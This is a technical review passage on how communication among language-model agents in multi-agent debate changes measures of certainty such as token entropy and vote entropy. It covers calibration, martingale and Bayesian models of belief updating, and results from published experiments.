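# How Communication Between Language-Model Agents Changes the Certainty of Their Final Answer

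## What it means for a group of agents to be certain

In what is usually called multi-agent debate, a developer gives several instances of a language model the same question and lets them read one another's answers and revise their own before the group settles on a final one. Each instance, with its own prompt, is an agent. Despite the name, the agents often seem to exchange notes more than they debate. Developers use such groups for mathematics problems, factual questions, code and grading the output of other models. The agents tend to end up agreeing, but it is less clear whether they have become more certain or only more alike, whether it matters which agents read which others' answers, and whether a group that has grown more certain is also more often right.

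Suppose seven agents have to judge whether a piece of code is correct. Working alone, four answer yes and three answer no. Each agent then reads the other six verdicts, with a few lines of reasoning for each, and judges the code again. The vote is now 7 to 0 for yes, although nobody has run the code. The tally is the same whether the three dissenters found a mistake in their own reasoning, went along with the majority, or would have switched on a second reading without seeing the other verdicts. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, ran panels of this kind with seven commercial models. One round of reading raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

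### The basic protocol

Most of this research follows the procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Every agent first answers alone. Each agent then receives the other agents' answers and reasoning, with an instruction to use them as additional advice and give an updated answer. This step can repeat for as many rounds as the developer's budget allows, and a majority vote usually decides the final answer.

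One of their examples is a word problem about a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent got the correct total, 595, at once. The other first answered 225, then 560 after reading its peer's response (it had fixed the rubies but not the emeralds), and then 595 after reading its peer again. In its last message, it agreed with the other agent and repeated that agent's numbers without any new calculation. So even when the group ended up right, we can't tell from the transcript whether the second agent worked the answer out or adopted it.

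Du and colleagues ran most of their tests with three agents and two rounds of debate on an early ChatGPT model, gpt-3.5-turbo. On a hundred arithmetic problems, a single agent got 67% right, a majority vote among agents that did not see each other's answers got 69%, and debate got 82%. On grade-school word problems the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, each with an error margin of around four points, so the gain from voting to debate there is weak evidence that debate helps. The agents almost always converged on one answer, but Du and colleagues report that this answer was sometimes wrong and that the agents still confidently affirmed it.

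A debating group has an advantage over a single agent both because it makes several attempts and because its members communicate. The silent majority vote is an important comparison because it keeps the several attempts but removes the communication. Agents in a debate also get to think about the question more than once, which is a further confound. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by running every question twice. In the debate runs, three copies of a small open model answer alone and then read each other's responses for three rounds. In the control runs, each agent goes through the same number of rounds and gets the same messages without the peers' responses. Without such a "second look" control, it is hard to attribute a change of mind to the peers.

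Papers number the rounds differently. Du and colleagues call the first answers, which each agent gives alone, round 1, while Shu and Batra and colleagues call them round 0. "Blind round" is a safer name for this first pass.

The pattern of who reads whom is the communication topology. Zhao, Chen and Su (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, compare the common ones:

- In a chain, each agent reads only the agent before it, for example a planner, then a solver, then a critic, then a judge who gives the final answer.
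- In a star, several workers answer separately and a central agent, the orchestrator, reads them all, sends back feedback and in the last round writes the answer.
- In a full mesh, every agent reads every other agent, as in the original debate recipe.
- In a hybrid, workers read both the orchestrator's feedback and one another.

Their baseline is a single agent that reads only its own earlier attempts. The term "debate" also covers different setups. In the version that Zhao and colleagues test, agents speak in a fixed order and later speakers see what earlier ones wrote in the same round, so only the first speaker answers without having seen another agent's answer. The topology affects how certainty changes and determines whether certainty can be measured cleanly before the agents communicate.

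### Three measures of certainty

**Token entropy.** A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Entropy condenses that distribution into a single number:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

The sum runs over all tokens v. If one token has probability 1, the entropy is 0 bits. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit and four give 2 bits, while a 90/10 split between two tokens gives 0.469. (Some papers use natural logarithms, which shrinks every figure by a factor of about 0.69.)

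An answer has hundreds or thousands of tokens, so researchers have to combine the values for each token. *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems* (2025) uses the average per token and treats a lower value as greater confidence. Zhao and colleagues also record totals for each agent and each round. A 200-token answer at 0.3 bits per token totals 60 bits, while a 1,000-token answer at 0.1 bits per token totals 100 bits, so the longer answer has a lower average but a higher total. If agents write more after reading their peers, the average can therefore indicate that certainty rose while the total indicates that it fell.

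Computing exact token entropy also requires the full list of probabilities. Commercial interfaces typically return only the text, or at most the probabilities of the top 20 tokens, which is why Zhao and colleagues used open models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in their main experiments. Another limitation is that token entropy reflects differences in wording as well as meaning. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. A model that splits its probability among them has high token entropy even though it is certain of the answer.

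One way to measure a group's certainty is to count the agents' final answers and ignore the probabilities inside each model. The simplest measure is the vote share, the fraction of agents that gave the most common answer, which is 57% for a 4–3 vote and 100% for 7–0. The other common measure is the entropy of the vote fractions, which is 0.985 bits for a 4–3 vote, 0.863 for 5–2, 0.592 for 6–1 and 0 for 7–0. Entropy falls by 0.12 bits when the first of three dissenters switches to the majority answer and by 0.59 when the last one does, so an average over many questions depends heavily on how often a single dissenter remains.

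With more than two possible answers, groups with the same vote share can have different vote entropy. Votes of 4–3 and 4–1–1–1 both give the leading answer four of seven votes, but the second has higher entropy (1.66 bits) because the other three votes are split among three answers.

Engelson and Dagan (1996), in *Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora*, used vote entropy to find the examples on which a committee of statistical classifiers disagreed, so that people could concentrate their labelling on those. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, use it to decide when a debate between language-model agents may stop. Their cut-off rises with the number of agents. On a question with four options, three agents have to be unanimous before the debate ends. For seven agents, the formula gives a fairly lenient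 cut-off of about 1.25 bits, so a 4–3 split counts as convergence.

**Stated confidence.** The third approach is to ask the agents how confident they are. Bilgin and colleagues have each agent attach a score from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) to its answer at every turn. Others ask for a percentage or a phrase. This works with any model, including closed ones, and takes almost no extra computation. However, the stated confidence is also generated text, and it need not match the model's probabilities or how often the model is right.

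### How individual doubt and disagreement add up

A single vote doesn't show how certain an agent is. If asked the same question many times, an agent might answer A in nine runs out of ten and B in the tenth. Those frequencies form a probability distribution over answers, and the entropy of that distribution measures how uncertain the agent is. *CUSP* (Yu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) estimates this entropy for models that answer questions about images. It draws ten extra responses from each model and uses a language model to group them by meaning, so that different wordings of the same answer count as one.

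Now average the distributions of all the agents. The entropy of this average is the pooled entropy, and it splits exactly into two parts:

pooled entropy = average within-agent entropy + between-agent disagreement

In symbols, for K agents with distributions p₁ to p_K and average p̄:

H(p̄) = (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ) + (1/K) Σₖ KL(pₖ ‖ p̄)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), which measures how far one distribution is from another. Its average over the agents, each compared with the pool, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The identity follows from writing log₂(pₖ/p̄) as a difference of logarithms, which turns each KL divergence into −H(pₖ) − Σ pₖ log₂ p̄. Averaging over the agents replaces pₖ with p̄ in the second term, which then equals H(p̄), so the average KL is the pooled entropy minus the average individual entropy. The identity holds whether or not the agents are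 independent, honest, or good at the task.

In an example with two agents and two possible answers, A and B, the first agent puts 90% on A and 10% on B, written (0.9, 0.1), and the second holds (0.1, 0.9). Their pooled distribution is the average, (0.5, 0.5), which has 1 bit of entropy. Each agent alone has 0.469 bits, so the agents' own uncertainty accounts for 0.469 bits of the pooled entropy and their disagreement accounts for the other 0.531. If the second agent then reads the first agent's answer and adopts its view entirely, the pooled distribution becomes (0.9, 0.1) and its entropy falls to 0.469 bits. The whole drop comes from the lost disagreement, because each agent is as uncertain as it was before.

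| First agent | Second agent | Pooled entropy | Within agents | Between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

If two agents move from the opposed views in the first row to the shared (0.7, 0.3) in the third, the pooled entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.881, although both agents have become less sure. The last two rows have the same pooled entropy, but in one both agents are completely unsure, and in the other two fully convinced agents contradict each other. *CoE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related sum and argues that the remedies differ as well: hesitant models may need better prompts or more samples, while convinced models in conflict need some way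 of settling it.

The last row also covers vote entropy, because a vote count treats every agent as if it put probability 1 on the answer it gave. The within-agent term is then zero, and all of the pooled entropy is disagreement. For the seven code judges, the vote entropy of 0.985 bits at the start and 0 at the end fully describes how split the votes were, but not how close any judge was to voting the other way.

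Token entropy is usually the wrong measure to use as the within-agent term in the identity. The identity requires every agent's distribution over the same set of final answers, whereas token entropy covers every word of the reasoning, including its phrasing. The two are closest on multiple-choice questions, where a researcher can read the model's probabilities for the option letters when it answers. Even then, those probabilities depend on the reasoning the agent has already written. An agent that has just argued at length for B may put nearly all its probability on B, even if a fresh run of the same agent would have argued for C.

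### Certain and correct

None of these quantities measures whether the answer is correct. If every agent assigns 100% probability to the same wrong answer, the group has zero pooled entropy and a vote share of 100%. To relate certainty to correctness, a researcher needs questions with known answers and a way to compare confidence with results.

The basic concept is calibration. A source of confidence scores is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

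Suppose a group answers ten questions. On five, its confidence is 0.9 and four answers are right. On the other five, its confidence is 0.6 and two are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 (0.9 against 0.8) and 0.2 (0.6 against 0.4), which average to an ECE of 0.15. The group is overconfident, but its confidence still helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, since its more confident answers are right twice as often.

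AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that second property. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has six right answers and four wrong ones, so there are 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher score in 2. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a score that ranks no better than chance gives 0.5.

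Suppose the agents then talk, and the group ends up with a confidence of 0.95 on all ten questions and gets seven right. Accuracy has risen from 60% to 70%, but the ECE has worsened from 0.15 to 0.25, and the AUROC has dropped to 0.5 because identical scores cannot rank the answers. The user gets one more correct answer but loses any hint about which three are wrong. Rescaling every confidence to 0.7 would bring the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.5. Lin and colleagues make the general point that a constant forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still give no information about which answers to trust. They also warn that ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins, enough to change which of two methods looks better, so small differences in ECE between papers deserve little weight.

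Vote share can serve as the confidence score. Disagreement can indicate error, at least among voters who have not conferred. In *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (1999), a committee of statistical taggers labelled the words of a text. Their disagreement, measured by vote entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.25 on words that the tagger labelled correctly and 0.66 on words that it got wrong. If reading one another's responses makes a panel vote 7–0 on nearly every question, most of the confidence scores will be identical and will no longer help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

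### Why the measures can disagree

"The group became more certain" can therefore mean several things, which need not happen together. When a dissenter switches to the majority answer, vote entropy falls, but that agent's token entropy may well rise. This can happen because the agent is weighing two conflicting arguments it has just read, or simply because it writes a longer reply and the researcher sums entropy over tokens. If every agent keeps its answer, vote entropy stays the same, even if each agent has become more or less certain. Stated confidence can also change on its own, since an agent may write "5 out of 5" after reading that its peers agree, without any change in its distribution over answers.

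Comparing entropy between models can also mislead. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Llama models mostly stayed below 100 in total token entropy per question, while Qwen3 models ranged from 100 to 1,000 yet were more accurate, apparently because they use many tokens to check their own work. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat entropy as a predictor of correctness whose meaning depends on the model and the task, not as a universal measure of uncertainty.

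Du and colleagues found a clear case in 2023 of a group whose votes showed uncertainty even though every member reported being sure. On questions where the underlying model was unsure of a fact, its copies gave different answers, but each copy reported high confidence in its own answer when asked directly.

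## What mathematical models predict about belief over rounds

Agents that read one another's answers usually become more certain. A simple mathematical model of debate provides a baseline for judging this increase by showing how certain agents would become if the exchange carried no information about which answer is right. In this model, reading peers' answers does not change an agent's expected belief in the right answer, but the agent still becomes more certain on average.

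### Beliefs as counts

A language model can give different answers when asked the same question twice, so Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe each agent by a list of positive numbers α, one for each possible answer. The numbers work like votes the agent has already counted. An agent with (3, 2) on a yes/no question has a belief of 3/5, or 0.6, in "yes". An agent with (30, 20) has the same belief, but that belief is much harder to change.

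To answer, the agent first draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α, which is centred on the agent's belief and is narrower when the parameters are larger. The agent then draws an answer from those probabilities. The overall chance of answer k is αₖ's share of the total, αₖ/Σα.

In the next round, the agent counts the answers of everyone it reads, including its own last answer, and adds the counts to its numbers:

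αᵢ(t) = αᵢ(t−1) + cᵢ(t)

The process resembles a Pólya urn, in which a player draws a ball and returns it together with another of the same colour. It is also Bayes' rule for an agent that treats every answer as an independent observation of the probabilities it is trying to learn. But answers from copies of one model are hardly independent, and an agent that counts its own answer is treating its own output as new evidence. The mathematical model also leaves out the content of the arguments, so a careful derivation and a bare guess each add 1 to an answer's count.

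### Why the expected belief stays put

Call the right answer number 1. Let pᵢ be agent i's belief in it before the update, S the sum of the agent's numbers, and n the number of agents it reads, itself included. The agent's number for the right answer is then S·pᵢ. If c of the n answers are right, the new belief is

pᵢ(new) = (S·pᵢ + c) / (S + n)

Each answer adds exactly 1 to the total, so the denominator is fixed and only c is random. Agent j answers correctly with probability pⱼ, so the expected value of c is the sum of the pⱼ over the agents that i reads. Now assume that the average belief of those agents equals agent i's own belief:

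(1/n) Σⱼ pⱼ = pᵢ

This is the mean-consistency condition. It makes the expected value of c equal to n·pᵢ, and therefore

E[pᵢ(new)] = (S·pᵢ + n·pᵢ) / (S + n) = pᵢ

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. In models that treat belief in the right answer as a martingale, some debates raise that belief and others lower it, but the average across debates stays the same from round to round.

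The condition holds in a full mesh of agents with identical starting beliefs, because they all read the same answers and so share one belief in every round. It also holds for an agent that reads only its own last answer. It can fail on other graphs. In an example from Choi and colleagues, four agents on a ring each start with (1, 1) and read themselves and their two neighbours. If only agent 1 answers correctly, it and its neighbours move to a belief of 0.4, while agent 3, opposite agent 1, drops to 0.2. The agents that agent 3 reads, itself included, now have an average belief of 0.33, so its expected belief rises in the next round.

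The group as a whole gains nothing on average, because the expected losses of Agent 3's two neighbours exactly cancel its gain. Those neighbours now read agents whose beliefs are on average lower than their own. Choi and colleagues prove a similar result for agents with different starting beliefs in a full mesh. If each agent's numbers add up to the same total, the individual beliefs drift but the pooled belief is a martingale.

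### Why certainty grows anyway

In an example with three agents in a full mesh, each agent starts with the numbers (3, 2), which give it a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. Each agent gives an answer, then adds all three answers to its numbers.

| Right answers out of three | Probability | New belief in the right answer | Entropy of the new belief (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.750 | 0.811 |
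| 2 | 0.432 | 0.625 | 0.954 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.375 | 0.954 |
| Average | | 0.600 | 0.937 |

The average belief is still 0.6, as the theorem requires, but the average entropy has fallen from 0.971 to 0.937 bits. In debates where only one answer is right, entropy instead rises to its maximum of 1 bit, and the agents end up undecided. When none is right, they become more certain than before and favour the wrong answer.

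The average fall is not a quirk of these numbers. Entropy is a concave function, which means that the entropy of an average of several distributions is at least as large as the average of their entropies (Jensen's inequality). The proof above works for each possible answer, not just the right one, so the whole belief distribution has an expected next value equal to its present value. It follows that

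E[H(p(new))] ≤ H(E[p(new)]) = H(p)

with equality only if the belief cannot change. This step from the martingale to entropy is an elementary deduction made here and not a result from *Debate or Vote*. Falling entropy is thus already what we should expect from a model with no expected gain in correctness. When experimenters measure a fall in entropy over the rounds of a real debate, the fall alone is no evidence that the debate is helping.

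The same result follows without peers. If an agent with (3, 2) only rereads its own answer, its belief moves to 0.667 with probability 0.6 and to 0.5 with probability 0.4. The mean is again 0.6, and the expected entropy falls to 0.951 bits. In this example, more than half of the fall in entropy in the three-agent debate would also occur if a single agent reread its own answer.

The group's majority vote can also become less accurate while the expected belief stays constant. Before the exchange, at least two of the three agents are right with probability 0.648. If they vote again after the exchange, the probability falls to 0.642, because all three votes now depend on the same first answers. In this small example, debate makes the agents more certain and the vote very slightly worse.

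Real agents converge much faster than these imaginary ones. The chance that the three imaginary agents vote unanimously rises only from 28% to 31% after one exchange. Even if their initial numbers were close to zero, so that they believed whatever the first vote suggested, the chance would reach only 52%. In Shu's panels of code judges, unanimity more than doubled in one round, to 95%. The comparison is rough, since those panels mixed different models and questions of varying difficulty, but it suggests that real agents follow a majority far more readily than the counting rule allows.

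An agent that adopts the majority answer also breaks the martingale. In the example, the average accuracy of an individual agent would rise from 60% to 64.8%, the same accuracy as a vote on the first answers. The group's answer would not change, so an experimenter who tracks individual accuracy would see an improvement that doesn't help anyone who reads only the group's answer.

### How much voting explains

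Voting on the agents' first answers helps if the right answer is the most likely one. With two options and a belief of 0.6 in the right answer, a vote among five independent agents is right 68% of the time. Choi and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the probability that the vote is right. The bound approaches 1 as the group grows, though in this example it takes effect only above 50 agents. If the most likely answer is wrong, adding agents makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

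Choi and colleagues ran groups of five agents on seven benchmarks to separate the effect of voting from that of talking. The benchmarks covered arithmetic, grade-school word problems, professional medicine, formal logic, common sense (two tests), and picking the better of two chatbot responses. The agents were copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1-8B. The table gives average accuracy across the benchmarks, in percent.

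| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Vote on first answers, no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Full mesh, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Full mesh, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Sparse graph (ring), 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

On average, voting alone improves accuracy more than debate does. With Llama, voting raises accuracy 10.4 points above a single agent's, while the best form of debate raises it 7.9 points.

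However, the results behind these averages vary by model and benchmark. With Qwen, the vote beats the two-round full mesh on only two of the seven benchmarks, arithmetic and word problems. The vote scores 99% on arithmetic against 76% for the full mesh, but both methods average about 73% on the other six benchmarks. With Llama, the vote wins on five of the seven. Overall, debate rarely beats the vote by much and is sometimes far less accurate.

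Larger models gave similar results. With three GPT-4 agents, the vote and one round of debate scored within one point of each other on each of four benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on word problems and the full mesh scored 94.0%. None of these models is close to the best available in late 2026.

The method used to extract answers can change whether voting or debate scores higher. Choi and colleagues told their agents to put the final answer in curly brackets, and on word problems voting among Qwen agents scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. When they extracted the answers with the method of Du and colleagues instead, voting scored 67.0% and debate 75.3%. Some of debate's advantage in earlier work may therefore come from agents learning from one another how to format their answers.

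The experiments also test the martingale itself. Choi and colleagues report that average individual accuracy (before any vote) stays essentially flat over five rounds of full-mesh debate, but their series begins after the first exchange. Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 81.4% when agents worked alone to 54.0% after that exchange, and its accuracy on word problems fell by ten points. Random drift averages out over many questions, so it does not explain losses of this size. On formal logic, Qwen's accuracy also fell in the later rounds, from 49.4% in round 1 to 40.5% in round 5. Llama, by contrast, gained four points on a common-sense test in the first exchange.

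A more direct test compared the accuracy just before a round with the average accuracy over five reruns of that round from the same starting point. In six comparisons, all on formal logic, the two differed by between 0.5 and 2.3 points. The martingale seems a fair approximation for many later rounds, but the first exchange can meaningfully raise or lower accuracy, which the model does not account for.

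If neutral updating is the problem, a bias towards correct answers should fix it. Choi and colleagues demonstrate this by freezing any agent's answer as soon as it is correct, which requires knowing the correct answers. Qwen's average after five rounds of full-mesh debate then rises to 82.9%, well above the vote. They also tried two rules that don't require this knowledge. One let agents keep an answer that matched the majority, and the other let them adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both rules brought two-round debate up to about 76%, just below the plain vote. This makes sense because a majority can hardly steer agents to a result better than its own.

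### Letting confident answers count for more

Other researchers look for a bias that does not require the answer key. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, change one part of the counting model: an answer now adds its author's stated confidence w, between 0 and 1, instead of always adding 1. The new belief becomes a weighted average,

p(new) = λ·p + (1 − λ)·q

where q is the share of all stated confidence that went to the right answer, and λ is S divided by S plus the total confidence. Belief therefore moves towards q. If agents tend to be more confident when they are right, q should on average exceed p, and the expected belief rises from round to round. A process like this, whose expected next value is at least its present value, is a submartingale.

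In the running example, suppose agents have a confidence of 0.8 in right answers and 0.4 in wrong ones. After one round, the expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to 0.638. If these values are swapped, it falls to 0.561. Sharing confidence therefore helps to the extent that agents are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, and does harm if they are more confident in wrong ones. The theorem alone does not show that sharing confidence helps.

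The published proof also has a gap. It replaces the expected value of a ratio with the ratio of expected values, even though total confidence can vary with the share that goes to the right answer. Suppose right answers have a confidence of either 1 or 0.1, equally often, and wrong answers always have 0.54. Right answers are then slightly more confident on average, as the theorem assumes, but the expected belief in the example falls just below 0.6 because one very confident answer moves the belief less than in proportion to its confidence. The gap closes under the stronger assumption that right answers exceed any given level of confidence at least as often as wrong answers do.

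The models that Zhu and colleagues tested, again Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, did not give reliable confidence scores before training. The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward confidence scores that matched correctness, which raised AUROC on a set of hard questions from 0.576 to 0.754 for Qwen and from 0.644 to 0.763 for Llama. They then trained the models on debate turns, rewarding both correct answers and well-judged confidence. At one point the agents stopped engaging with their peers and only gave an answer, so the researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced".

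After training, five agents debating for five rounds usually beat a vote among the untrained models. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions not used in training, rose from 29.0% to 35.2% for Llama and from 33.5% to 35.0% for Qwen. On the familiar benchmarks, the gains were often around a percentage point or less.

Because these models had also learned to pick correct answers, the improvement is weak evidence for the confidence mechanism itself. A better comparison is with models that received similar debate training without the confidence reward. When both versions chose starting answers the same way, the one with confidence scored higher on all eight benchmarks for Qwen and on seven of eight for Llama, mostly by small margins. This suggests that confidence helped, though the trained agents may not have used it as the formula prescribes.

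Zhu and colleagues' second proposal is to draw ten candidate answers and start the debate from the five that differ most. This raised the chance that at least one starting answer is right from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Their proof that this helps assumes that debates succeed more often when they start from more distinct answers. That assumption is doubtful in the counting model, because replacing a second copy of the right answer with a new wrong one increases diversity but lowers every agent's belief in the right answer. In ordinary debates, the correlation between initial diversity and the gain from debate was positive but tiny (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama). Diversity helps only if the agents can recognise a good answer that few of them gave.

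### Training agents to criticise what they read

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add that ability to the model directly. After reading its peers, an agent adds their votes and also a second set of numbers β, which stands for its own assessment of their arguments. They call this "private critique". Its advantage δ is the amount that β adds to the right answer, on average, beyond what the agent's present belief would have added. Under the mean-consistency condition, the votes still cancel out and only the critique moves the expected belief:

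E[p(new)] = p + δ / (S + m + w·n)

Here m is the total that the critique adds, and w is the weight the agent gives to each of the n votes.

Suppose our agents with (3, 2) add a critique worth 2 votes, of which 1.5 on average go to the right answer. A neutral critique would give that answer 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 votes, so δ is 0.3. With w = 1, the expected belief rises by 0.3/10, from 0.6 to 0.63. The next round begins with a total of 10 instead of 5, so the same advantage adds only 0.02, and in the round after that it adds 0.015. Steady, useful criticism has diminishing returns because the more votes an agent has already counted, the less new evidence moves its belief.

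The final vote helps less as the agents' answers become more alike. Liu and colleagues derive a bound for the vote that treats N agents whose answers have correlation ρ as N/(1 + (N−1)ρ) independent voters. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.7. Because the gains from critique are small and correlation grows, accuracy should rise for a round or two and then stall or decline. Accuracy followed this pattern on three of the four mathematics benchmarks in their experiments.

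In training, the model writes several solutions to a problem and is shown two of them, preferably one with its most common answer and one with its second most common. It then writes a new solution and is rewarded if the final answer is correct. A control model gets ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, without the debate step.

With five agents and one round of debate, the control version of Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 54.2% across the four benchmarks when the agents voted on their first answers and 53.6% after debate. The version trained on its own disagreements went from 56.7% to 61.6%. For a 4-billion-parameter model, training raised the average gain from debate from 0.1 to 3.5 points. Two of the benchmarks come from the AIME competition and have only 30 problems each, so single scores are noisy, but the averages improved for all three models tested. Debate still lowered the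 trained 4-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH500 benchmark by about a point.

Better critique may be the cause, though Liu and colleagues concede that δ is hard to measure directly. They had a language model grade written critiques on a nine-point scale, and the average rose from 3.2 to 3.7, a modest change from a low base. The trained agents also corrected wrong answers more often on all four benchmarks and gave up right answers less often on three, which is stronger evidence. The skill seems rather specific to the training material, since debate added less than one point to the vote when the researchers tested the maths-trained model on common sense, medicine and chatbot responses.

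### One good answer as a seed

A rival account is more optimistic about debate even without special training. It comes from Hu and colleagues (2025), and Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, set it out next to the martingale theorem. Here an agent's answer depends on a hidden "concept" θ, roughly its understanding of what the question is about. When the agent reads its peers, it updates its belief about the concept:

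P(θ | question, answers) ∝ P(θ) · P(question | θ) · Πⱼ P(answerⱼ | θ)

An answer's weight now depends on how much more likely it is under one concept than under another. Suppose an agent initially considers the right concept and a misconception equally likely. Two peers write vague responses that are each twice as likely under the misconception. A third writes a clear derivation that is ten times as likely under the right concept. The combined odds are 10 × ½ × ½ = 2.5 to 1 in favour of the right concept, or 71%, whereas the counting model would favour the misconception because two of the three responses support it.

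Hu and colleagues call such a response a correct seed. They prove that expected correctness in the next round is higher when the pool of answers contains a seed than when it does not. Because this result compares two different pools, it does not by itself show that accuracy improves from one round to the next. Under further conditions, they also prove that debate can beat the initial majority vote.

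The formula also compounds errors, because it multiplies the answers together as though each were separate evidence. If five copies of a model repeat the same misconception at 2 to 1, the odds against the truth reach 32 to 1. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the same latent-concept analysis as the basis for MoLaCE, a method for countering confirmation bias in models. It warns that correlated responses can entrench a shared mistake, although diverse ones can strengthen a correct hypothesis.

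Yoa and colleagues consider the two theories compatible. Debate is neutral when the agents are interchangeable and each answer counts the same, and it is useful when one answer carries more information than the rest and the other agents respond to it. The disagreement comes down to the empirical question of how often a model recognises better reasoning than its own when it reads it. The training results above suggest that ordinary small models do so only weakly.

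The paper proposes holding a debate only when it is likely to help. A leader agent answers alone, and the procedure stops if the probabilities of the tokens in its final answer indicate confidence. Otherwise the leader consults one other agent at a time, first a critic, then a supporter and if necessary an "expert", and stops as soon as its own answer looks certain enough. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, this procedure scored 87.2%, compared with 80.0% for a single agent, 86.4% for a vote among seven and 74.8% for an ordinary three-agent debate. The procedure used about 1,100 tokens per problem, while the vote used 5,200 and the debate 11,800. With GPT-4.1 mini, all the methods scored between 73.0% and 74.2%.

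The cost saving is impressive, but the experiment is a weak test of the seed theory. The proof that selective debate improves accuracy assumes that the leader often encounters a correct seed when it is unsure, and that a seed raises its accuracy by a fixed amount, so its assumptions largely guarantee the conclusion. The main comparison also lacks a leader that reconsiders its uncertain answers alone, so some of the gain over the single agent might come from reconsidering rather than from debate.

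### Averaging, and agents that leave the range

So far, agents have reacted to discrete answers. If they also tell one another their probabilities, an older model applies. In the DeGroot model, a standard description of how opinions spread through social networks, each agent moves part of the way towards the opinions it reads:

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + ε Σⱼ (xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k))

Here xᵢ(k) is agent i's belief in round k, the sum covers the agents that i reads, and ε is the step size. If ε is small enough, each new belief is a weighted average of old ones. Such an average lies between the lowest and highest old beliefs, so no agent can leave the range of the initial beliefs. The same bound applies to the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each agent also gives some weight to its initial belief in every round.

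Averaging predicts that agents that agree more will be individually less sure, while counting predicts that they will on average be surer. For example, if the two opposed agents from the earlier entropy table, with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1, both move to the average of 0.5, their pooled entropy stays at 1 bit, but all of their disagreement becomes individual doubt. Averaging exchanges disagreement for doubt in the same way on any graph where each agent has equally many readers and sources.

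Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, tested whether real agents stay within the bound. They gave three agents a list of symptoms and asked them to pick the five most likely diseases from a list of 42 and give each a probability. The agents were arranged in a ring, and in each of five further rounds, every agent saw its own last response and that of one neighbour. There were 90 runs, covering ten cases with three repetitions on each of three open models.

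Agents' probabilities often moved outside the range of their starting values. In one run with Llama 3.1-70B, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above every agent's starting value. At least one agent's probability for the correct disease exceeded the initial maximum by more than 0.10 in 77% of Llama runs, 23% of Qwen3-32B runs and 27% of gpt-oss-20b runs.

With a margin of only 0.02, about 75% of runs count as escapes for every model. But each run has three initial values and fifteen later ones, and if all eighteen were pure noise around the same level, the largest would be among the later ones 83% of the time. Noise alone could therefore explain small escapes. Llama's average overshoot of 0.22 is harder to dismiss, but the other two models' averages of 0.07 and 0.08 might be little more than noise.

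To explain the escapes, Pokharel and Dantu add a third force. Each agent has a hidden anchor bᵢ, a belief that it never states but keeps moving towards:

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) − α Σⱼ (xᵢ(k) − xⱼ(k)) − βᵢ (xᵢ(k) − bᵢ)

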